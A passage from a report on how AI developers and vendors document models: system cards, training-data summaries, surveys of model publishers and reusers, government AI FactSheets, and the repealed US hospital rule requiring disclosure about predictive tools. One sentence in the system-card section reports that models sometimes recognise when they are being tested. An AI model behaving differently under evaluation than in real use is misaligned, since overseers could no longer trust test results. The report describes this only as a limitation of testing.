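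Risks to groups of people are also poorly covered elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI. *MÖVE (2026)*, a benchmark for the German public sector, checks models' documentation against requirements in the EU's Code of Practice. It warns that when documentation is inadequate, the institution that adopts the model has to assess the risks instead of the developer. A public authority or an employer is usually less able to do this.

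Developers also have gaps in their own knowledge. The average score on the index's section on usage data is only 25%. IBM and Writer, which do well on it, disclosed that they lack information from deployers about how much customers use their models and for what. This supports the argument that information about a model's use rarely reaches its developer, even when the developer wants to be open.

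The index covers only public information, not what developers tell their customers in confidence. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that developers increasingly share information privately, and that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this. An integrator with a good contract may therefore know much more than the table shows.

### Training data and the EU's public summaries

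Companies disclose least about training data. On the five indicators about the data's properties, such as its size and languages, companies average 15%, and eight of the 13 score zero. The average is 26% for computing power and 31% for how companies acquired their data. Copyright lawsuits give developers a strong reason to withhold details about their data. Only IBM names its sources of licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals.

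The public summaries of training content that the AI Act requires may change this. Wan and colleagues aligned some of their new indicators with the official template for these summaries and expect scores to rise in later editions.

A developer could fill in every box of a summary without telling readers anything useful. The AI Accountability Lab, which has developed a method for assessing these summaries, argues that their quality depends on whether they serve the purposes for which the Act requires them, as well as on the usual qualities of a good document. A copyright holder, for instance, would need enough detail to judge whether a developer probably used its work. The lab also notes that there are several ways to combine scores on separate criteria into one grade. Averaging the scores could give a respectable grade to a summary with excellent formatting but no useful list of sources.

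Even a good summary of the training data may be of little use to an integrator. A list of the main websites would not show how the model treats a gap in someone's career, though it might show that the model was trained on very little Polish text.

### System cards of 30,000 words

Large developers publish most of their test results in system cards, which have grown long. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards in September 2026, along with release pages and evaluation reports, and counted about 476,000 words. They report that system cards averaged 30,700 words and that Anthropic's were the longest on average. The 30,700 average must cover only some of the 22 documents, because 22 of that length would total about 675,000 words.

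Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that accompanies the comparison, lists OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, which takes about two hours to read at 240 words a minute. Someone comparing it with two rival cards of similar length would need most of a working day to read all three, before testing anything.

xAI has moved in the same direction from a much lower starting point. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation of this kind. A longer card is clearly an improvement when the alternative is almost nothing.

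Integrators also have to repeat the reading often. The website lists eight OpenAI models released between August 2025 and September 2026, roughly one every two months. It lists seven from Anthropic between April and September 2026, two of which share a card. A small integrator could spend a lot of time checking which facts about the previous model still hold.

A card published on launch day, as o3's was, is early enough for a company deciding whether to adopt the model. Missing risk results are a more common problem than late cards, as most companies in the transparency index did not publish these results at release. A late card causes the most trouble for integrators whose customers expect the newest model immediately, because they must either wait or release a product without having read about its risks.

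The cards' length matters more because they are hard to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that some concentrate on capabilities, while others give more space to safety tests or to the decision to release the model. The number of numerical results ranges from a handful to dozens. Developers often design their own tests, so two cards may have few tests in common. Sometimes they have good reason to do so, because existing tests no longer measure what concerns them.

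Two developers' scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. One may have used only part of the test, allowed the model more time to reason, or given it better tools. Many familiar benchmarks have also become too easy, so the best models all score near the top. Harder tests show the differences between models again, but their scores can't be compared with those reported for earlier releases on the old tests.

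Some of the most important claims are harder still to compare. OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model", which no single test could establish. Anthropic reports that its models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and acknowledges that this makes it less certain they would behave the same way in normal use. An integrator needs to know about that limitation but could easily miss it by reading only the table of results.

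### Long reports and short ones

The best argument for long reports is that they make it harder for a developer to publish only its flattering results. Specialists also need the details of a test to judge whether it was sound, and some then explain the results to others. Campsie and colleagues point to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose analyses of individual system cards are often as long as a book. His work is useful, but readers who depend on a 28,000-word document hardly benefit from an explanation that is just as long.

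Software can do some of the searching. When Wan and colleagues compared their AI agent with their own team, the agent found information the team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found on eight. It did best with facts scattered over many web pages. It missed more than it added on questions about how a company had built its model, where the answer was usually deep inside a few long documents. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so experts had to check its findings. The agent ran on a model from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

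An integrator could therefore ask a chatbot what a card contains about Polish, or about bias in hiring. But this wouldn't alert the integrator to problems it hadn't thought to ask about.

Campsie and colleagues took the opposite approach and reduced each model's documentation to the size of a trading card. The card for GPT-6 Astra highlights its results in advanced mathematics and unfamiliar games. It also includes the caveat that the model's "business-process tests still leave substantial work unfinished", which is the part that would interest the maker of a hiring tool. The cards are meant for anyone curious about AI. What a summary includes depends heavily on its intended reader, and an integrator would have given the mathematics much less space.

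A short document would help integrators most if the developer wrote it for a particular use and linked every figure to the page of the long report that describes the test. No developer could do this for every possible product, but developers could start with a few pages on each use they consider high-risk. Some already list these uses, as Anthropic does with the screening of job candidates. If several developers ran the same few tests under the same conditions, integrators could compare their models. Developers may not have agreed to this yet because some of the comparisons would be unflattering.

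## Surveys and interviews with the people who write and read the documents

An audit can show that a model card has no limitations section, but not whether the writer ran out of time, had no test results or chose not to discuss limitations. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed both writers and readers: 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their own software. Most of the reusers would count as integrators. The publishers had not necessarily trained a model from scratch, and 60% of them described their role as integrating models.

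### Who answered the survey

To find publishers, Ajibode and colleagues collected the details of about 505,000 language models and found public email addresses for 5,981 of the models' 90,351 contributors. To find reusers, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for software that loads models from Hugging Face, and found another 20,787 addresses. Between 15 April and 15 May 2026 they invited 697 publishers and 1,838 reusers to take part. About 7% of the publishers and 5% of the reusers did. Nearly half of the invitations were never opened.

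The researchers picked some people at random and others because they had been active in the previous six months. Two-thirds of the reusers who replied came from the recently active group, compared with 30% of the publishers. Some of the differences between publishers and reusers may therefore come from how the researchers picked them.

People who have just struggled with a badly documented model also have more reason to spend 15 to 20 minutes on a questionnaire about it. Ajibode and colleagues respond that many reusers were neutral about how easy it is to choose a model, so the sample isn't just people with a grievance. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the respondents resemble the 95% who never replied.

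The samples are small as well. In the survey's main result on documentation, 22% of publishers (11 out of 50) said they fully document more than 80% of their models. Even if these 50 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 13% and 35%. The survey is therefore more useful for identifying common problems than for estimating how common they are.

### Why writers leave things out

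Almost half of the publishers said they fully document at most 40% of their models. They decided for themselves what counted as full documentation, and someone checking their cards against a template would probably have been stricter. The survey also asked how often various obstacles kept them from fully documenting a model.

| What gets in the way | Publishers who answered "always" or "often" |
|---|---|
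| Time pressure or deadlines | 64.1% |
| Technical complexity of recording every detail | 38.5% |
| No clear standard for what to include | 28.2% |
| Little demand for detailed documentation | 28.2% |
| Uncertainty about what is safe or appropriate to disclose | 17.9% |
| Competitive concerns | 12.8% |
| Confidential details of the dataset | 12.8% |

(The percentages fit 39 answers, so 11 of the 50 publishers seem to have skipped this question.)

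Time pressure ranks well above every other reason, while competition, which economists and lawyers tend to stress, ranks near the bottom. But lack of time is also the easiest reason to admit to. A publisher who found time to run six benchmarks but not to test for bias chose what to prioritize, and may still report that choice as a lack of time.

Interviews give a better idea of the reasons for such answers. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) spoke to 17 developers in the US and EU who had documented generative models on open platforms. One developer at a startup that makes small, efficient models believed that tests for bias and false statements existed, but said the company was focusing on efficiency first because that helped sell the models. Another asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses".

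Several developers doubted that anyone would read their documentation. One had documented ethical considerations at length and never received a comment on the section about bias and limitations. Another said that users skip the documentation and ask for advice on the chat platform Discord. These developers may be underestimating their readers, since an integrator who rejects a model after reading about its limitations has no reason to tell them. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, 37.5% of reusers called documentation critical when choosing a model, second only to the model's size, but some may have meant installation instructions rather than warnings.

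Developers also report what is easy to measure. One team tested its model on FairFace, a benchmark for bias in images of faces, because it was simple to run and others had used it. The team published nothing on how often the model made things up, because its developer rarely saw companies use benchmarks for that. Another interviewee would choose "whichever is the easiest and most quantifiable to document", and considered bias too hard to document because it varies between cultures. Tang and colleagues point out that researchers can measure bias and toxicity across cultures, so some of this difficulty comes from a lack of training. Leaving out a score can be sensible, though. A developer of a storytelling model omitted the standard benchmarks because a mathematics score wouldn't be useful to a novelist.

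Some of the reasons were legal or commercial. One developer had trained on copyrighted material and feared legal trouble from distributing the dataset. Developers in that position may give a dataset's size but withhold details that could reveal a violation. At one company, a vice-president must approve any dataset release.

The developers were also unsure whose job it was to report problems. One saw no need to report gender bias because the training data was public, and guessed that someone else was probably checking. Others worried about liability because listing a model's suitable uses might seem to make them responsible for unlisted uses, so some preferred a broad disclaimer. One team pasted the same disclaimer into every card it published. This helps explain the vague warnings that Chae and colleagues complained about, which give the writer a little protection and require no testing.

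The same developers wrote more when someone asked for it or when it was someone's job. The startup tested models much more thoroughly for particular customers than for open release, because the customers wanted proof that the models worked in their critical uses. On another team, the company's ethics staff tried to provoke offensive output and helped write the section on risks, the only part of the card the developers hadn't written themselves. One of the fuller cards that Tang and colleagues reproduce, with its details disguised, rules out using the model to assess people for employment, which the maker of a hiring tool would need to know first.

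Seventeen interviews can show that a reason exists and how it affects what people write, but not how common it is. The participants had volunteered to talk about documentation, so they probably care about it more than most publishers do. The survey's low figure for competitive concerns is compatible with the interviews, because most people who publish models on Hugging Face have few trade secrets to protect, unlike the large companies in the transparency index.

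### A disagreement that may be partly about names

Ajibode and colleagues asked publishers where they record 20 kinds of information about a model, and asked reusers where they expect to find each kind. The answers differed significantly for 16 of the 20. The researchers conclude that much of the information exists but is in the wrong place, so reusers lose time even when a publisher has been thorough.

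Three of their examples suggest that the problem is smaller than this. The percentage in each row is the share of the group that gave that answer.

| Information | Where publishers put it | Where reusers expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | README file (65.0%) | Model card (37.7%) |
| Training settings | README file (67.5%) | Configuration file (42.0%) |
| Model name | Name of the repository (56.1%) | Model card (40.6%) |

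But a model card on Hugging Face is the README file, as the site's documentation confirms. Test results that a publisher puts in the README are therefore already in the model card, so at least some of the disagreement about evaluation results is probably over what to call the file.

The other two rows describe real differences, but only the one about training settings seems important. A programmer repeating the training can load the settings directly from a configuration file, but would have to copy them by hand from a README and might make mistakes. Few people will struggle to find a model's name, because it is part of the web address.

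Naming may not explain all of the first row either. Many models also have a GitHub repository with a separate README. The reusers in this survey came from GitHub, and the questionnaire apparently didn't distinguish between the two files, so some may have had the GitHub one in mind. If a publisher updates the results in one README and forgets the other, an integrator could mistake an old figure for the current one.

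Ajibode and colleagues made their data available, so another researcher could merge "README" and "model card" into one answer and rerun the tests. Until someone does, 16 out of 20 is best treated as an upper limit on how often the two groups really disagree.

### How reusers cope

Ajibode and colleagues asked publishers and reusers to choose their three main worries about reusing a model. Among reusers, 42.1% chose performance that falls short of the publisher's claims, 31.6% chose incomplete or unclear documentation, and 25.3% chose results they can't reproduce. Publishers were as worried about hidden bias and contaminated training data as about performance, with 32% choosing each. Only 18% of them chose incomplete documentation.

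The ten-percentage-point gap between the groups on performance could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. The reusers' ranking is more informative. It also fits Kadasi and colleagues' tests of sentiment classifiers, with the same caveat that the reuser's data may be harder.

When a card leaves something out, reusers described four ways of coping:

- They look elsewhere, for instance in the GitHub repository, its list of reported problems or the research paper.
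- They ask other people on Discord or Reddit, or ask an AI assistant.
- They run small tests of their own, including measurements of speed and memory use.
- They give up and choose a better-documented model.

Many reusers combine these approaches. One starts with GitHub and its discussions, then runs local tests, and turns to forums and AI assistants as a last resort. Another checks the repository and papers and, "if the uncertainty remains", avoids the model for anything like a real product or uses it only for comparison in experiments.

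Testing is the best of these methods for questions about performance, since it uses the reuser's own data. The maker of the hiring tool can run 500 Polish applications through a model and learn more than it would from any model card. But testers can find only the problems they think to look for. Testing also can't show whether the training data was lawful or whether the developer plans to withdraw the model. An AI assistant may give a plausible answer that nobody has checked.

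The workarounds also duplicate effort. If a publisher saves two hours by leaving out a test and 30 integrators each run it themselves, the integrators spend 60 hours in total. They have little reason to send the results back, so the next integrator has to run the test again. The publisher hears no complaints and may conclude that nobody wanted the information.

Of the reusers who answered, 40% said that choosing a model was easy, 8.6% said it was hard, and the rest were neutral. Ajibode and colleagues attribute the 40% to effective workarounds rather than good documentation. That is possible, but these reusers may equally have chosen from the few famous models with long model cards, and some may have found the choice easy because they didn't check very much.

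### Tracing a model past its parent

Publishers on Hugging Face can record where a model came from by naming its "base model" in the machine-readable block at the top of the model card. The site then displays a link to the base model. If every publisher did this, a reader could follow the links back to the original model.

Only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of reusers said they had traced a model further back than its immediate parent. The obstacle publishers chose most often was that the information is scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and research papers (54.0%). For reusers, it was that the creators hadn't documented the base model (45.3%). Some also struggled to separate the effects of several rounds of fine-tuning, merging and compression.

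Ajibode and colleagues attribute the low figures to missing information rather than lack of interest. The obstacles support this, but the figures might also be low because many projects don't need the whole history. 11.6% of reusers say they do nothing to verify a model's origins, which the researchers themselves describe as a conscious decision to trust an institution and save time.

Those who do verify a base model mostly rely on what others say about it. Among publishers, 60% use the site's tags and model cards, 56% use academic papers and 48% consider the organisation's reputation. Only 24% of publishers and 14.7% of reusers inspect the model itself. A false or outdated entry could therefore pass through several models before anyone examined the files.

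The two groups also wanted different reforms. Publishers favoured standard names, version numbers that show how much has changed, and a diagram of each model's ancestry. Reusers favoured a compulsory model card template and a requirement to declare which models a publisher had built on. Ajibode and colleagues see a trade-off, because whatever saves publishers effort tends to create work for reusers.

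Neither publishers nor reusers were enthusiastic about AI bills of materials. When asked which reforms people would resist, 32% of publishers and 20% of reusers chose tools that generate these lists, and no publisher named such tools as an improvement. One publisher compared recording every data source to counting grains of sand on a beach. A reuser objected that the tools "can't actually see inside the model" and so produce incomplete or invented entries. A tool can automatically copy a base model's name into a list only if somebody has recorded that name.

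### A form for companies that sell to local government

Most of the publishers discussed so far gave their models away. A vendor trying to sell to a city has a stronger reason to answer questions, because the city can refuse to buy if the answers are poor. But in 2023, staff in San José, California, found vendors hesitant to provide information about privacy and data use, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page. Other public agencies had the same difficulty, and about 50 of them met that November. In March 2024, their new coalition published the AI FactSheet, a standard form for vendors.

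The questions in the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* would suit a city considering buying the hiring tool. The city could learn what data the vendor used for training and testing, how well the tool performs, and under what conditions it performs poorly. The vendor also has to explain whether a customer can keep the old model after an update, and whether anyone independent has studied the system for bias. If so, the city can ask to see the study.

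*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what vendors wrote on a form with 23 open-ended questions that more than 300 public bodies have used. The researchers collected 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored each form from 1 to 3 using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit.

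| Subject | Result for the 39 sheets |
|---|---|
| Intended use and its limits | 16 got the top score |
| Training data | 22 got the lowest score and 10 the middle one |
| Performance | 21 gave no results, and none got the top score |

The vendors were best at describing what a product is for, such as helping staff process building permits. Their answers about training data were often too general to be useful. One wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another wrote that its data was diverse and came from the internet.

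Of the 21 vendors that gave no performance results, 18 mentioned a way of measuring performance. Other vendors gave a number without describing the test. One chatbot maker reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", while another reported precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%. A buyer can't tell from these figures which chatbot is better, because the second company may have used much harder questions. Results on a public dataset would have allowed a comparison, but none of the vendors reported any.

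Some vendors answered the question about performance by citing savings, such as a 70 to 90% reduction in the time it takes to write a report. A city would reasonably want to know both this and how many of the reports contained mistakes.

Kuehnert and colleagues acknowledge that the scores involve judgement. The criteria didn't match the form question by question, so the researchers had to decide which answers counted towards which score. A top score also doesn't necessarily mean that the buyer has enough information. For example, the maker of a writing assistant earned a top score for training data by explaining that it trains on a sample of text from free accounts after removing personal details. That answer is specific and important for privacy, but it doesn't help a buyer work out whether the assistant will suit the people the city serves.

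### Three purposes for one form

Kuehnert and colleagues found that people wanted three things from the FactSheet. Vendors often treated it as an advertisement, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs", because the coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable register and the form may be the first thing a customer sees. Agencies wanted evidence for judging whether a product was good and safe enough, and most vendors also supported stricter assessment in principle. Both groups hoped, less explicitly, that the form would help them build a working relationship.

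These purposes require different answers to the same question. Suppose the maker of the hiring tool has the Polish and English test results from its notice to employers, and is answering the form's question about the conditions under which the product performs poorly. The answers below are invented.

| Purpose | What the vendor might write |
|---|---|
| Advertising | "The tool delivers outstanding results in English and supports many other languages." |
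| Assessment | "It placed 19% of 500 qualified Polish applications below the line, and 6% of 2,000 English ones." |
| Starting a relationship | "Results are weaker in Polish. Tell us which languages your applicants use and we will go through our tests with you." |

A vendor that gives the second answer in a public register risks losing customers to a rival that has never tested its tool in Polish. The coalition's review doesn't remove this risk, because it mainly checks whether sheets are complete, not whether they are accurate. Some agencies can interpret the answers better than others, and some don't want technical detail at all. One official cared only about how the product would "solve the problem".

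Vendors gave two other reasons for short answers. The first was that anything they write to a government may become public under freedom of information laws. One said an answer "could get right into your competitor's hands", and another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Small firms without legal staff were particularly worried.

Vendors also don't always know the answer, because many build on a model from a company such as OpenAI and have no access to information about its training data. Some suggested replacing that part of the form with a list of common models to choose from, since "everyone is using GPT". This would save time, and an agency that knew the exact model and version could look up the developer's system card.

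These explanations are much more convincing for the 22 sheets with almost nothing on training data than for the 21 without performance results, because a vendor can test its own product.

### The form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet can't support a proper technical evaluation on its own, and works best as the start of a conversation. An agency can use even a weak answer to decide what to ask next. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through mandatory human review. A buyer could ask who reviews the system's output, what they look at and how often they overrule it. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the form alone, and suggest combining it with independent audits, pilot projects and tests.

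Ravit Dotan, a co-author of the study, gives more direct advice in *New research*, a summary for TechBetter. Dotan advises agencies not to expect vendors to reveal everything at the start, and to judge a sheet by whether it contains enough to begin a serious discussion. Dotan also advises vendors not to use the sheet as a brochure.

The best support for this view is an agency official's account of a vendor that felt safe enough to give an imperfect answer because it knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'". The two sides then worked on the system together. But this is one account, and the study didn't compare agencies that followed up on the answers with agencies that didn't. The participants had all chosen to work with the coalition or deal with its form. The researchers also volunteered with the coalition and ran the study in partnership with its leaders, which gave them access to people who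 rarely talk to academics but may have made them more sympathetic to the form.

Conversations have drawbacks that a public document doesn't. If 40 cities are considering the same hiring tool, the vendor may have to explain its Polish results 40 times, and a small city may have no one who can follow the explanation. Applicants and journalists don't hear these conversations at all. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that agencies share their experience of products with one another, which would reduce the repetition but still wouldn't inform the public.

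A more specific form might get better answers before the first meeting. Vendors now answer three questions about performance in one open text box, so they can choose which to address. The coalition could instead ask for the number of test cases, where they came from, who judged the results and how many were wrong. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend research on whether more specific requirements work better, and mention a New York City law that prescribes how to measure bias in hiring software. Specific questions would also give both sides something definite to discuss when they meet.

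### What readers ask for, and what they don't know to ask for

A conversation also depends on the buyer knowing what to ask, and an older study suggests that many buyers don't. Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people who developed or used large language models in ten private organisations. They included programmers, designers, product managers, lawyers and end users.

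People wanted different information depending on their work. Programmers and testers wanted technical details, such as how a developer had designed a model, so that they could choose one or find the cause of a fault. Designers and product managers thought more about what to tell customers. End users wanted to know whether they could trust the company behind the product. This supports Winecoff and Bogen's argument that no single document can serve every reader equally well.

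Of the participants, 53% mentioned design decisions and 47% mentioned the reasoning that led to a particular output. Only 22% mentioned the model's limits, and 2% mentioned measures of fairness. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional network and its contacts, so the sample doesn't represent the industry. The answers also date from early 2024 or before, and people who have worked with language models since then may well ask different questions.

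The low figures are still informative, because the researchers counted what came up in conversation. People may rarely mention a subject because it is unimportant to them or because it hasn't occurred to them. Several deployers admitted that they didn't know what harm an AI system could do, and so couldn't ask about it. By contrast, a team that tested models for quality knew that it needed information about the customers and end users to check for social bias, but couldn't get it from its position in the chain.

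Balayn and colleagues conclude that lawmakers can't decide what companies must disclose just by asking people what they need. Nobody they interviewed mentioned many of the items on earlier researchers' lists, even though they all made decisions about these systems. For example, an employer that has never heard of a hiring tool misjudging applications in another language is unlikely to ask the vendor how its tool handles Polish, so someone who knows about the problem has to put that question on the disclosure form.

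## Hospitals as a test of compulsory disclosure

In January 2025, US rules began requiring companies that sell hospital record software to answer a fixed list of questions about their predictive tools, whether or not the buyer knew what to ask. The government has since repealed the requirement, effective 28 December 2026. Because the EU has postponed most of its comparable duties, US hospitals are one of the few places where compulsory disclosure about AI has been tried.

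### A sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, supplied a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record and could alert staff if the risk passed a threshold.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test covering 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, in which they measured an AUC of 0.63. They also calculated the results of using an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended.

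| | Hospital stays | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 of 38,455 | 7% |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 of 38,455 | 18% |
| Sepsis cases that the model flagged in time | 843 of 2,552 | 33% |
| Alerts that were correct | 843 of 6,971 | 12% |

The model therefore missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

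Much of the gap between the two AUC figures may come from timing. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. But by then doctors may already have suspected sepsis and ordered tests or drugs, so they would learn little from a high score. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. A hospital can choose another threshold to trade missed cases against false alarms, but this can't improve the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

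A hospital that adopted the model before 2021 had no published independent test to consult. It couldn't learn from Epic's AUC alone how Epic had defined sepsis, how early a score had to rise to count as a success, or how many alerts its own nurses would get.

Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model in which AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital, while the second learns from each hospital's own patients.

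The second version performs much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But staff received a great many alerts, and only a small share were correct, as with the forged certificates described earlier. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally.

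### The 31 questions

The disclosure requirement came from HTI-1, a rule that the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised in late 2023. ONC is the part of the US health department that certifies record software. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls HTI-1 the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

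DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) points out that the rule applied only to certified software, not to healthcare software in general. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified software.

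ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists the 31 facts, or "source attributes", that a company had to provide in plain language about each predictive tool it supplied. They range from the tool's funding to its record on fairness. The table matches some of them with decisions a hospital might make about a sepsis model.

| Source attribute | Decision it could inform | Could the company answer "not available"? |
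|---|---|---|
| Whether the tool informs, augments or replaces clinical judgement | Whether a nurse can start treatment after an alert | No |
| Which patients the training data included and excluded | Whether to use the tool for children or pregnant women | No |
| Use of race, sex, language and similar facts as inputs | Which groups to compare when checking for bias | No |
| Accuracy in test data from the same source as the training data | Whether the tool is worth considering | No |
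| Accuracy in data from elsewhere | Whether to buy it now or run a trial first | Yes |
| Studies of its effect on deaths or length of stay | Whether the benefit justifies the staff's time | Yes |
| Accuracy in local data | Whether to keep it, adjust it or switch it off | Yes |
| How often the developer updates it | When to repeat the hospital's own test | Yes |

A company could mark 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable. Nine of those concern evidence from outside the developer's own data, and the sepsis model did badly on outside data. The rule also didn't prescribe a measure of accuracy. A company in Epic's position could apparently have complied by reporting an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 and stating that it had no outside tests. That would still have been useful, because a buyer would have seen that outside tests were missing and could have run a trial, but the buyer would not have learned how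 many alerts to expect.

The software had to show the attributes to "a limited set of identified users". Patients and the public had no right to see them, and a nurse who received an alert might not have permission to open them.

The rule covered other companies' tools only if the record company supplied them as part of its own product. If a hospital bought a stroke detector from a start-up and connected it to its records, the record software had to provide fields where the hospital could enter the detector's attributes, but the rule didn't require the start-up to disclose those attributes.

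Companies also had to analyse and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supplied, including risks to safety, fairness and privacy. Nobody had to test whether the published answers were true. To become certified, a company attested that its software met the decision-support requirements, and the certifying body verified that the company had made this attestation. The risk of misleading answers is real. California's letter opposing the repeal describes a settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI developer over false claims about its products.

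The rule did little to send information from users back to developers. Certified software had to let clinicians give feedback on decision aids based on published evidence, such as reminders drawn from a treatment guideline, and let hospitals export that feedback, but it did not have to do this for predictive tools.

### Whether hospitals test their tools and read about them

Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the company that supplied their record software, so HTI-1 would cover the most common source of models. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins and those belonging to a larger health system were more likely to test.

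ONC's analysis of the 2024 survey gave higher figures, with about four in five hospitals testing for accuracy and three in four for bias. The two analyses may have counted answers differently. Both also rely on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital could answer "yes" after a thorough study or a brief check of a few records. Both surveys predate the disclosure duty, so neither can show whether it led to more testing.

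In August 2022, California's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision-making tools. According to the California Department of Justice (2026), many hospitals relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and knew little about how the vendor had built it. Some removed race from the data but didn't report checking whether this reduced bias. The department's letter doesn't give the number of hospitals behind each finding, so it's unclear how common these problems are.

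There appears to be no public count of how often anyone opened the source attributes. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), which proposed the repeal, states that the regulator had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had done so. It also cites an April 2025 letter in which an association of record-software companies reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the attributes. These companies knew the product well, but they had to pay for compliance and wanted the duty removed.

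The evidence on the other side mostly concerns what people say they want. The American Medical Informatics Association, a professional body for specialists in health data, cited a survey of doctors in its comments to the regulator (AMIA, 2026). Of those doctors, 78% said information on how an AI tool's performance is monitored would be useful, and 72% said the same of performance and validation data. Doctors can value such information and still never open it during a shift. AMIA's physician members said they might not always look at it but would distrust a tool that didn't offer it.

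California also cites the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 members who answered its March 2025 survey rated AI transparency as important, and the coalition later introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. People who join such a group are more interested in the subject than most, but the 36 health systems are better evidence of demand than the survey because they used the cards.

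### The proposal to repeal the requirement

ONC published the repeal proposal, known as HTI-5, on 29 December 2025, almost exactly a year after the deadline for companies to comply. The proposal would remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revise seven others. One revision would remove the duty to manage risks and all the source attributes, which the regulator also called the AI "model card". Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* summarises the regulator's reasons as "a lack of demonstrated clinical utility" and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

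Besides the lack of evidence that anyone read the attributes, ONC argued that the expected benefits had not appeared. When it adopted HTI-1, ONC estimated that hospitals would choose more accurate sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. It now said it had found no research showing that the disclosures had improved hospitals' choice or use of AI. It added that health record companies faced strict duties while other technology companies selling similar tools did not, and that the requirements discouraged innovation.

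The complaint about unequal treatment is partly fair. A hospital comparing Epic's tool with a start-up's might have had 31 answers about Epic's and only a brochure about the start-up's. But this is as much a reason to extend the duty as to abolish it, and ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal authority to treat all such tools alike.

AMIA called the repeal premature because there was less than a year of experience with the requirement. It asked how the regulator had searched for evidence and whether it had monitored the requirement's effects. The companies had already paid to build the displays, so the remaining cost was mainly maintenance. AMIA's main point about readers was that hospital AI committees use the information to evaluate products, and that it was never chiefly for clinicians treating patients.

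California objected that executive orders alone can't justify repealing a rule. It argued that if hospitals struggled to use the model cards, the regulator should improve them. Its letter gives examples of what hospitals might miss without such information. In one, a widely used algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients often had less access to care and so cost less, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A careful buyer might have asked about this if the output had been clearly described as predicted cost.

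### The final rule

ONC finalised the repeal on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final rule removes 14 criteria, down from 34 in the proposal. But it still removes the predictive model cards and the risk-management duty completely, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The $1.55 billion in that title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

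A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule. Some commenters argued, as AMIA did, that the cards' real readers are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. The regulator acknowledged the value of transparency but replied that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that compliance discouraged investment. It also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

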